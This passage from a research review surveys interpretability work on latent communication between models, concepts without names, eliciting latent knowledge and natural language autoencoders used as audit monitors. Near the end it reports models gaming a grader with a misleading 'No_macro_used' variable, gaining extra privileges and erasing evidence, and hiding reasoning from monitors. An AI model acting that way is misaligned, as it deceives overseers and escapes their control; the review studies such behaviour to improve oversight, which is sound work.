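| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Draft-KV, Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.5 | 36.4 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Draft-KV, Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.5 | 35.9 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| Draft-KV with split evidence, Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.3 | 15.1 | 42.5 | 35.2 | 34.6 |

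Replacing the right message with a wrong one left the gain from Cache-to-Cache unchanged, so that gain came from the fuser, but it removed the whole gain from Draft-KV. The Draft-KV receiver also did more than copy the sender's answers. In a test on science questions with a smaller sender, it corrected 58 of the sender's 241 wrong answers and changed only 10 of the 931 right answers (about 1%) to wrong ones. When it read the same draft as text, it changed 7% of the right answers to wrong ones.

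Draft-KV differs from Cache-to-Cache mainly in that it copies the sender's states after the sender has written a draft answer. A small linear map converts the keys and values from that draft. When Wu and colleagues instead used the sender's states over the question and retrained the map, the receiver scored 43.6% with the right message and 43.5% with the wrong one. The sender could answer 61% of the questions in that test, but almost none of this knowledge reached the receiver until the sender had begun to write.

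This is relevant to prompts such as "My name is Maria", where an explainer receives activations from before the target has expressed the fact. It fits the low scores for planted biographies, but it does not prove that the sender's states lacked the answers, since a more powerful map might have found them.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, invented four pairings of nonsense words for each question and showed them only to the sender. The receiver had to choose which of the four matched a given word. With the sender's cache, a Qwen3-8B receiver was right every time in three runs of 500 questions. With a cache from equally well-formed but irrelevant pairings, it was right 23 to 25% of the time, about what guessing would give. When it received the cache for a different question, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using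 the cache's contents.

On ordinary benchmarks, the same receiver did about as well with another question's cache as with the right one. On a medical test, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache but gained little from the sender's work on that question. Cheng and colleagues also tried Cache-to-Cache's released fuser on a task where the receiver needed information that only the sender had, and found no sign that the receiver obtained it.

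The message's content sometimes helps on ordinary questions. Zhang and Emu (2026) found in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that a Qwen3-4B receiver gained 15 points on a mathematics test from the sender's message. A message from a different problem produced 8.3 of those points, and content specific to the problem produced the other 6.7. Crediting the whole gain to the sender's reasoning would therefore overstate its contribution by more than a factor of two.

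### Relaying and acquiring

These experiments involve two kinds of success. A model relays a fact if it can state it only while it is receiving the message. It acquires a fact if training puts it in the model's own weights, after which the sender is no longer needed. The student that recognised threes acquired something, as did the students in the subliminal learning experiments. The receiver of the nonsense words only relayed the answer, because its performance fell to chance when the message no longer contained it.

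Only relaying is evidence that an explainer can report knowledge it does not possess. Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because the facts they used did not exist until the test. Wu and colleagues' results are less controlled, but they show relaying from a Llama model to a Qwen model, which is encouraging for explainers from a different model family than the model they explain.

In both studies, though, the information was already in text that the sender had read or written. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the sender and receiver were copies of the same model, so the receiver would have computed the same cache if it had read the pairings itself. Neither study shows a receiver reporting a fact that exists only in the sender's weights. The planted biographies and secret words remain the more direct evidence for that kind of transfer.

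Acquiring the target's knowledge would undermine an explainer even if it made the explainer's answers more accurate. Suppose an explainer has learned from a target's training data that Maria likes ramen, and further training then teaches the target that she likes sushi. The explainer may still answer "ramen", whatever the target's new activations contain. The PersonaQA explainers trained on the biographies behaved much like this.

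Subliminal learning suggests that an explainer could also acquire a target's traits by accident. Bauer and colleagues trained their explainers partly on text that the target had written. This was harmless in their case because the target had learned nothing that the explainer lacked. But if an auditor did the same with a target that had a hidden preference, and the explainer came from the same original model as the target, the explainer might acquire the preference from text that never mentioned it. It might then report the preference whether or not it was reading it from the activations. Running the explainer on the original model's activations would help to reveal this, because an explainer that had acquired the preference could still report it.

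## Concepts for which the explainer has no word

A model can relay a fact only if it can put the fact into words. This was easy in the experiments described so far. Cheng and colleagues' receiver chose its answer from four options, and the Taboo explainers only had to produce ordinary words such as "moon". But a target may have learned something that the explainer has no word for, such as "Zephyrball" in PersonaQA-Fantasy.

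Barez and colleagues define a "concept" as a coherent and reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people have a natural description for it. They add that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

### Naming and describing

An explainer names a concept when it outputs the word or phrase for it, and describes a concept when it combines other concepts to narrow down what is meant. An explainer that has no name for a concept may still have everything it needs to describe it.

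Suppose Maria's favourite dish is now orvel, an invented cold, sour porridge of fermented barley. The target learned about orvel from thousands of recipes. The explainer was never trained on the word, but it has learned about barley, porridge and sourness. If the target's activation encodes orvel partly through these properties, the explainer could answer "a cold, sour barley porridge". This answer would convey target-only knowledge, even though the explainer cannot name the dish.

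A description that replaces a missing word may have to be long. Suppose the target distinguishes 1,024 equally common dishes, and each property applies to half of them, independently of the others. Naming a dish conveys 10 bits. "Cold, sour and made from grain" conveys 3 bits and leaves 128 candidates, so the explainer would need seven more properties to single out the dish orvel. Real properties overlap (many sour dishes are also cold, for example), so it would probably need more than seven.

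The description may also be only approximate. Suppose the target's vector for orvel has length 1 and is

v = 0.6 · sour + 0.5 · cold + 0.4 · barley + 0.48 · u

where the four directions are perpendicular and also have length 1. The explainer has no concept for u. The three properties it can state account for 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 77% of the squared length, which would be a good score for a natural language autoencoder. But u could be the reason the target treats orvel differently from every other cold porridge, for instance by never suggesting it to children. Someone who had read only the description would not predict that.

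In the worst case, the concept cannot be usefully described in terms the explainer knows. The target might treat 40 of the 1,024 dishes alike though no property known to the explainer separates them from the rest. The explainer could then only list them. Specifying an arbitrary set of 40 takes about 240 bits, and the list would not help a reader decide whether a new dish belongs.

### Names longer than one token

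Some concepts seem to have no word only because the tool used to read them shows one token at a time. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has to represent the concept of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". A tool that ranks single tokens may show "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

The Concept Lens method works in two stages. It starts from J-lens, an existing tool that ranks tokens by how strongly an activation would, on average, push later output towards them. In the first stage, the model receives the original text and one of the high-ranking tokens, and completes the token into a phrase. This produces a set of candidate phrases.

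In the second stage, the researchers put each candidate phrase into a fixed prompt, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They take the model's activations over parts of that sentence, subtract the usual activations at those positions, and average the results. This average mostly reflects the candidate phrase. The researchers then use J-lens to translate the average and the activation under study into their effects on later output, and score the candidate by how closely the directions of the two match.

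As a check, Gong and colleagues took words that the models normally treat as one token and split them in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". At least 98% of the time, the vector they derived from the two pieces was closer to the original word's vector than to any other in a set of 500.

The main test used 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that each hinted at an intermediate concept without naming it. The table shows averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A concept counts as found if it ranks in the top ten at any of the middle layers tested. The second row shows results for a variant of J-lens from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Template Lens, in the last row, chooses from a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

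| Method | Right phrase among the candidates | Right phrase in top ten | In top ten when researchers supplied the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Concept Lens is much better at picking out the right phrase from a set of candidates than at generating it. Its scores depend on the activation as well as the text. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired prompt, the ranking moved towards that prompt's concept.

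They also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model. In 16 to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fits the new concept entered the top ten and the old answer dropped out. With random vectors, this happened in less than 2% of trials.

This solves the problem of concepts whose names are phrases. It also helps with some descriptions, because a candidate can be any short phrase. For example, Llama answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but the method ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory one. English has no single word for that idea, but the model could build the phrase from words it had.

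Missing concepts pose a different problem because a model has to propose every candidate phrase, and in these experiments that model was also the one under study. A target that had learned about orvel could propose "orvel", and the method might rank it first, but the name would tell little to a reader who had never heard of the dish. An explainer without the word could propose only phrases such as "barley porridge".

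### Teaching by example

Examples can convey a concept that nobody has put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this on some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

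The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late, they collected positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with weaker ones that it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for a vector v with

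v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Among the vectors that meet this condition, they preferred those with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. A vector of zeros meets the condition trivially, so a working version has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The procedure uses no human labels, so it can find concepts that have no name.

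*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports how well this approach recovers concepts that have names. In the layer they mainly used, the condition held in 99% of unseen cases for concepts about individual pieces and in 76% for concepts used by the chess engine Stockfish.

The search produced many vectors, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions exemplifying the concept. It was trained on some of those positions and tested on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set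 of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the network's activations, using human games in one case and AlphaZero's games in the other. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many were used. This removed another 27.1%. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

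A concept counts as "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. A player might know an idea that rarely appears in human games, so passing this filter is only indirect evidence that people lack the concept.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. The researchers never gave the grandmasters a name or description of any concept.

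| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. A puzzle from one of the eight successes shows why words were of little use. The natural move is to put a bishop on e3, but AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

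Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. This description would fit many games, and they warn that their explanations may not capture the concept's depth. Yet the grandmaster who studied examples of the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The study does not establish that examples work better than words, because no group received descriptions. It also had no human control group like the students that trained on random positions. The researchers acknowledge that seeing any of AlphaZero's surprising plans might have prompted the grandmasters to look for unusual moves, but they think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves anyway. With so few players and puzzles, the result only suggests that experts can learn some concepts this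 way.

Learning the concept would be a success for an overseer, but in an explainer it would bring back the problem of acquired knowledge. Instead of describing an unfamiliar direction in prose, the explainer might avoid this problem by selecting the texts in which the direction is strongest and letting the reader work out what they have in common.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more interactive version, in which a model teaches a person a chess concept through examples and quizzes. The test is how accurately the person can then predict whether the concept applies to new positions. An arbitrary group like the forty dishes would fail this test, because a reader who had memorised the list would still have to guess whether a forty-first dish belonged.

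### New words for machine concepts

A person who has learned a concept from examples still needs a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts. They accept that it may always be possible to describe such a concept at length in existing words, but argue that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to define "house" every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse" without the word.

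They also think familiar words mislead. Researchers who found a unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of reviews called it a sentiment neuron, which suggests that the network's concept matches the human one. A new label would remind readers that the two probably differ.

However, a new word is not enough for someone to understand a concept. Hewitt and colleagues say that the concept must also be close enough to what the learner already knows, and cite the chess champions as people who could learn AlphaZero's ideas. Adding "orvel" to an explainer's vocabulary would shorten its answers, but its readers would still need the recipe.

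In a small demonstration, researchers trained a new word to stand for a language model's own idea of a good answer. Google's Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word's vector on the contrast between the best and worst. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The first request produced an effusive tiramisu recipe and the second a refusal, which gives a person some idea of what Gemma scores highly.

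### When a model describes its own new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further by asking the model what its new word meant. They added one token to the vocabulary of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only that token's vector, keeping all the existing weights fixed. In each of the 2,100 training examples, a question ended with "Give me a ~x answer", where ~x is the new word. The answers all shared a feature, such as being one sentence long, but none of the examples explained the word.

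They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word and gave it a twelve-question survey about what such answers are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the survey replies into one long description. To check the results, they put the synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended change it produced:

share of gap closed = (score with description − normal score) / (score of training answers − normal score)

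In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for single-sentence answers. Its answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The full results were:

| Feature of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
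|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, apart from the one for "like". Single synonyms usually did much worse, as we would expect if one existing word rarely covers a concept.

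Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms because they affect the model in ways people would not expect. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. A second model can therefore respond correctly to a description that a human reader would misunderstand, although the association may not be common to all language models, since Gemma and Gemini both come from Google. An explainer and reconstructor that train together could develop private codes in the same way.

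Some of the odd synonyms may have a simpler origin. They seem to reflect the word each vector started from as much as what the vector had learned. The researchers started the vector for short answers from the word "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the vector were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The vector for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone".

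An inaccurate description can also score well. The training answers for the last feature in the table were factually wrong, but the long description specified random words or strings of characters and no complete sentences. A judge would mark such replies as wrong too, so the description closed more than 100% of the gap.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the exercise with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and two new words. The model gave sensible synonyms, such as "brief" for short answers and "childlike" for answers aimed at schoolchildren. But when asked to describe the answers aimed at schoolchildren, it sometimes produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to output the new word, which the model had not been trained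 to write. A strange word in a description is therefore only weak evidence that the concept behind it is unusual.

All seven features in the table have ordinary English descriptions, so these experiments mostly show a model finding known words for a known concept. Hewitt and colleagues also trained one word for something harder to define: answers that are more probable under Gemini than its usual reply. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. But they tested descriptions only for the seven simpler features.

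An invented food would make a stricter test. Researchers could train a target model on recipes for orvel, a made-up cold porridge, and pass the model's activations to an explainer that had never seen the recipes. They could then give people the explainer's description and ask them to pick orvel out of a list of cold porridges.

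## Checking reports that the overseer could not have written

The orvel test would work because the researchers invented the dish and know which description is right. Someone overseeing a model that knows more than they do can train an explainer and read its reports, but on the questions that matter most, they can't write correct answers to train it on or check the answers it gives.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's defences. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences with good-looking videos keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the videos correctly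 in those cases, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report what it represents.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera. They also argue that it would be better not to have an AI searching for such plans at all.

### Two explainers with the same training score

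"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts by proposing to train a "reporter", which has the same role as an explainer. The reporter receives the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the correct answers only for scenarios they can follow, perhaps because a weak AI chose the actions and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenarios that nobody can follow.

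Two different reporters would get every training question right. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's state, then works out what a person would conclude from them. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, both answer "no" when a thief visibly takes it. When a person could not detect the theft, the translator still answers "no", but the simulator answers "yes".

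The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training, so they have the same loss, and training does not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios and a good fake fools them in 50. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 9,950, so training would favour the simulator.

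The human simulator combines two shortcuts that explainers already take. It uses only the video and the actions, which is equivalent to text inversion, and fills in the rest from expectations, which is equivalent to a prior answer. The explainer that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, apparently because of his name, did much the same thing. But it relied on its own expectations, and an overseer might notice when those are odd, whereas a human simulator's answers are by design the ones the overseer would find convincing.

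Randomly planted facts expose both shortcuts, because the answer can't be predicted from the text or from anyone's expectations. But researchers can only plant facts they already know.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. They do not argue that training would produce the human simulator, but they are concerned that nobody has an argument that rules it out, and they want a training method that works even in the worst case.

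### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments can partly answer whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In the addition set, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so "45 + 31 = 86" is false for Alice and true for Bob.

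The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This recreates the ambiguity of the SmartVault, because a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer get the same score on Alice's questions. Their scores differ only on Bob's questions, where the model's answer is often wrong.

The best kind of probe reached an AUC of 0.79. For comparison, probes trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The share of the gap it recovered was

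(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used for training. This rule needs no labels for hard questions. Results also varied by subject, with the best method recovering 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on school science questions.

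They also trained a detector on Alice's easy questions alone to flag anything unusual in the probes' outputs across layers. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could warn an overseer not to trust the model's answer, but it cannot supply the right one.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about explainers than about probes. A linear probe can hardly become a human simulator because it has no knowledge of people, whereas an explainer is a language model trained on a great deal of text expressing what people believe. Moreover, the researchers could answer even the hard questions.

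### Changing the activation or planting the answer

An overseer who cannot grade an explainer's answers directly can at least check whether those answers depend on the activations rather than the text, by swapping the activations while keeping the text the same. The explainer in the concealed-word experiment passed this test, since its descriptions changed with the copy of the model it was reading.

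An explainer could pass a test for change even if its descriptions were wrong, for example by writing "planet" for one copy of the target and "cloud" for another. The test also requires two versions of the target that differ in a known way, which an auditor of a single finished model may not have.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes creating the difference artificially. Researchers would add a vector to the target's activations that pushes it towards some persona while it reads an unchanged transcript, so a monitor that saw only the transcript would do no better than chance. Nobody has yet run the experiment in this form. It would need separate evidence that the vector had changed the target's behavior and that the altered activations still resembled those the explainer was trained on.

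Planted secrets go further, because they come with an answer key. The error rates they reveal can also help an auditor interpret a report about a secret that nobody planted. For Llama-3.3-70B, the explainer named a copy's own word at 14% of positions and another copy's word at 0.3% when all the copies read the same text. Suppose an auditor suspects that a new model is concealing the word "moon", and that roughly the same rates apply. A description that names the moon multiplies the odds by 0.14 / 0.003, or about 47:

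| Confidence before reading a description | After it names the moon | After it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.09% |

A hit is strong evidence for a suspicion that was already reasonable, but a single hit in a search through thousands of possible secrets is probably a false alarm. A single miss is almost no evidence against a suspicion, though misses at many positions would together provide some.

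The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the rates carry over. Models trained on the word game seem to represent their word nearly all the time, so an auditor should probably expect a lower hit rate for a secret the model learned in ordinary training.

AI agents audited Anthropic's reward-exploiting Haiku 3.5 model for a less obvious secret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the target's training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

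The result depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explainers trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but not of the idea of exploiting a reward model. They also gave some agents only the part of the training data that contained the planted documents. Those agents did well by searching it, and the autoencoder did not help them further.

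### Identifying an activation without describing it

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, because their training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. This check works on any activation and doesn't require a known correct answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, because a false description can also contain enough information to identify the activation.

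Denamganaï tested this in October 2026 on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test uses the reconstructor as a judge of competing descriptions:

score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

Here c is a candidate description, R(c) is the activation the reconstructor builds from c, and h is the real activation. The cosine is highest when R(c) and h point in the same direction. For each of 40 conversations, the explainer described one activation near the end, and the judge compared this description with up to eight alternatives.

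When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the correct description won all 320 comparisons. A language model then rewrote each description to make one claim false, leaving almost everything else unchanged. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user who was asking about trademark compliance. Against these versions, the original won only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Because this comparison covered only 35 conversations, the 95% interval is wide, from 47% to 73%.

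The table's last column shows how much further the rebuilt activation was from the real one when the judge read the alternative instead of the original.

| Alternative description | Original wins | Added error, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Written for another conversation | 100% | 23.86 |
| One claim falsified | 60.2% | 0.06 |
| One word swapped mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05–0.24 |
| Light paraphrase with every claim intact | not reported | 1.78 |

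A true description in new words therefore affected the reconstruction about thirty times as much as a false one in nearly the same words. Even with the original description, the rebuilt activation was about 22 degrees from the real one. Changing a single word moved it by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to that error, so the error barely grew. Similarly, someone 22 kilometres from a town who walks 1.6 kilometres sideways is then 22.06 kilometres away.

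Denamganaï thinks this test favors the autoencoder, because the judge trained alongside the explainer and compares each candidate with the real activation, which a human overseer could not do. A small probe on the reconstructor's output might work better than the cosine. It separated original descriptions from reworded ones with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on the falsified claims.

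The test also assumes that the explainer's original description is true, although the method is known to invent details. Suppose a perfect judge always prefers a true claim and guesses when both versions are false. If a fraction p of the original claims were true, the judge would prefer the original in p + (1 − p)/2 of the comparisons, which is 60.2% when p is about 20%. The result could therefore mean that the reconstructor barely responds to truth, or that most of the claims were false before they were altered, and either would be a problem for an overseer.

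All of the falsified claims were about the conversation, and anyone who had read it could have checked them. Denamganaï's experiment did not test claims about what the target knows or intends. Those could be easier for the reconstructor if the activation encodes them more strongly than details of the text, but nobody has shown that they are.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried a related check on single claims. They deleted a claim from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. They also found that claims appearing in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

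### Plausible claims and private codes

An explainer and a reconstructor that train together could also drift into a code that only they can read. Some early runs at Anthropic skipped the initial training on written summaries, and their descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that their current method would also produce such codes with enough further training.

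Tests have so far found little sign of information hidden in the explainer's wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should have destroyed anything hidden in the exact wording, but reconstruction got only slightly worse. This drop did not grow over training, though the quality of the writing did decline.

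Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. About one rewrite in twenty caused a loss of more than 25%, and a person reading the rewrites could not have told which ones.

These tests can detect a code in the wording but not one in the choice of claims. Suppose the explainer mentions medieval Japan whenever the target is processing a recipe. The reconstructor could learn to treat this false claim as a sign of recipes, and no paraphrase or translation would remove it.

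Another experiment, which Denamganaï summarizes, shows that an autoencoder can work well even when its claims are false. Researchers first trained one Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately false ones, then trained both with the usual reinforcement learning. The two autoencoders ended up explaining almost the same fraction of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. A language model judged only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second's.

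The ordinary autoencoder had started at 21%, so its descriptions became less plausible as its reconstructions became more accurate. At Anthropic, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over the same stage of training. The difference may come from model size or from the judges, but better reconstruction did not make descriptions more truthful in either experiment.

### Rewarding claims that a judge can verify

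A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders for 50 more rounds, adding a reward from a language model that credited verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the autoencoders lost some sensitivity to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they now use it only at the end.

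Training against a judge makes descriptions easier to trust where the judge can check them. Elsewhere, it doesn't determine whether the explainer becomes a direct translator or a human simulator. If the target reads "My name is Maria" and the explainer adds that Maria likes ramen, the judge can't check that claim. The explainer would score higher by spending the same number of words on something in the text. Its accuracy about the text is therefore weak evidence of whether it would be right about the ramen.

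### Use in audits and monitors

Anthropic's researchers mostly use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. The descriptions that mentioned Russian too early led them to faulty training data, and a separate method supported the account of the rigged calculator.

In several other cases, models seemed to be hiding something. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and called the variable a trick to mislead it, while the model's own output mentioned neither. Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions called the cleanup an attempt to avoid detection.

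In both cases, the researchers could confirm what the model did from the transcript. The descriptions added a motive, which is harder to confirm.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's measurements of whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspicion in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the suspicion itself, so they tried to change it. They made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in each. They also derived a vector from the contrast between a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without one. The measured suspicion rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.

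Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks show only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The added vector partly answers this objection, because it came from prompts that contained different information about testing. But the vector could still represent the topic of testing rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

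Researchers can also check a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of Opus's activation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector.

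This ties the description to something that affects the model's choice. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers incur a penalty, in which case the model would respond to it whether or not the original description had captured a belief.

Compute is also a problem for routine monitoring, because the explainer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered it impractical to do this for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text so that one description could cover all of it. Descriptions of invented tool results became more revealing as the stretch grew, up to the length of the invented passage. Secret words became harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's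 turn and the average diluted them.

By December, Anthropic was nevertheless running production monitors built on tools that describe activations in text. Lindsey (2026), who reports this in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that the tools are not reliable enough to serve as a primary defence. Part of the motivation is that models increasingly work things out without writing them down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

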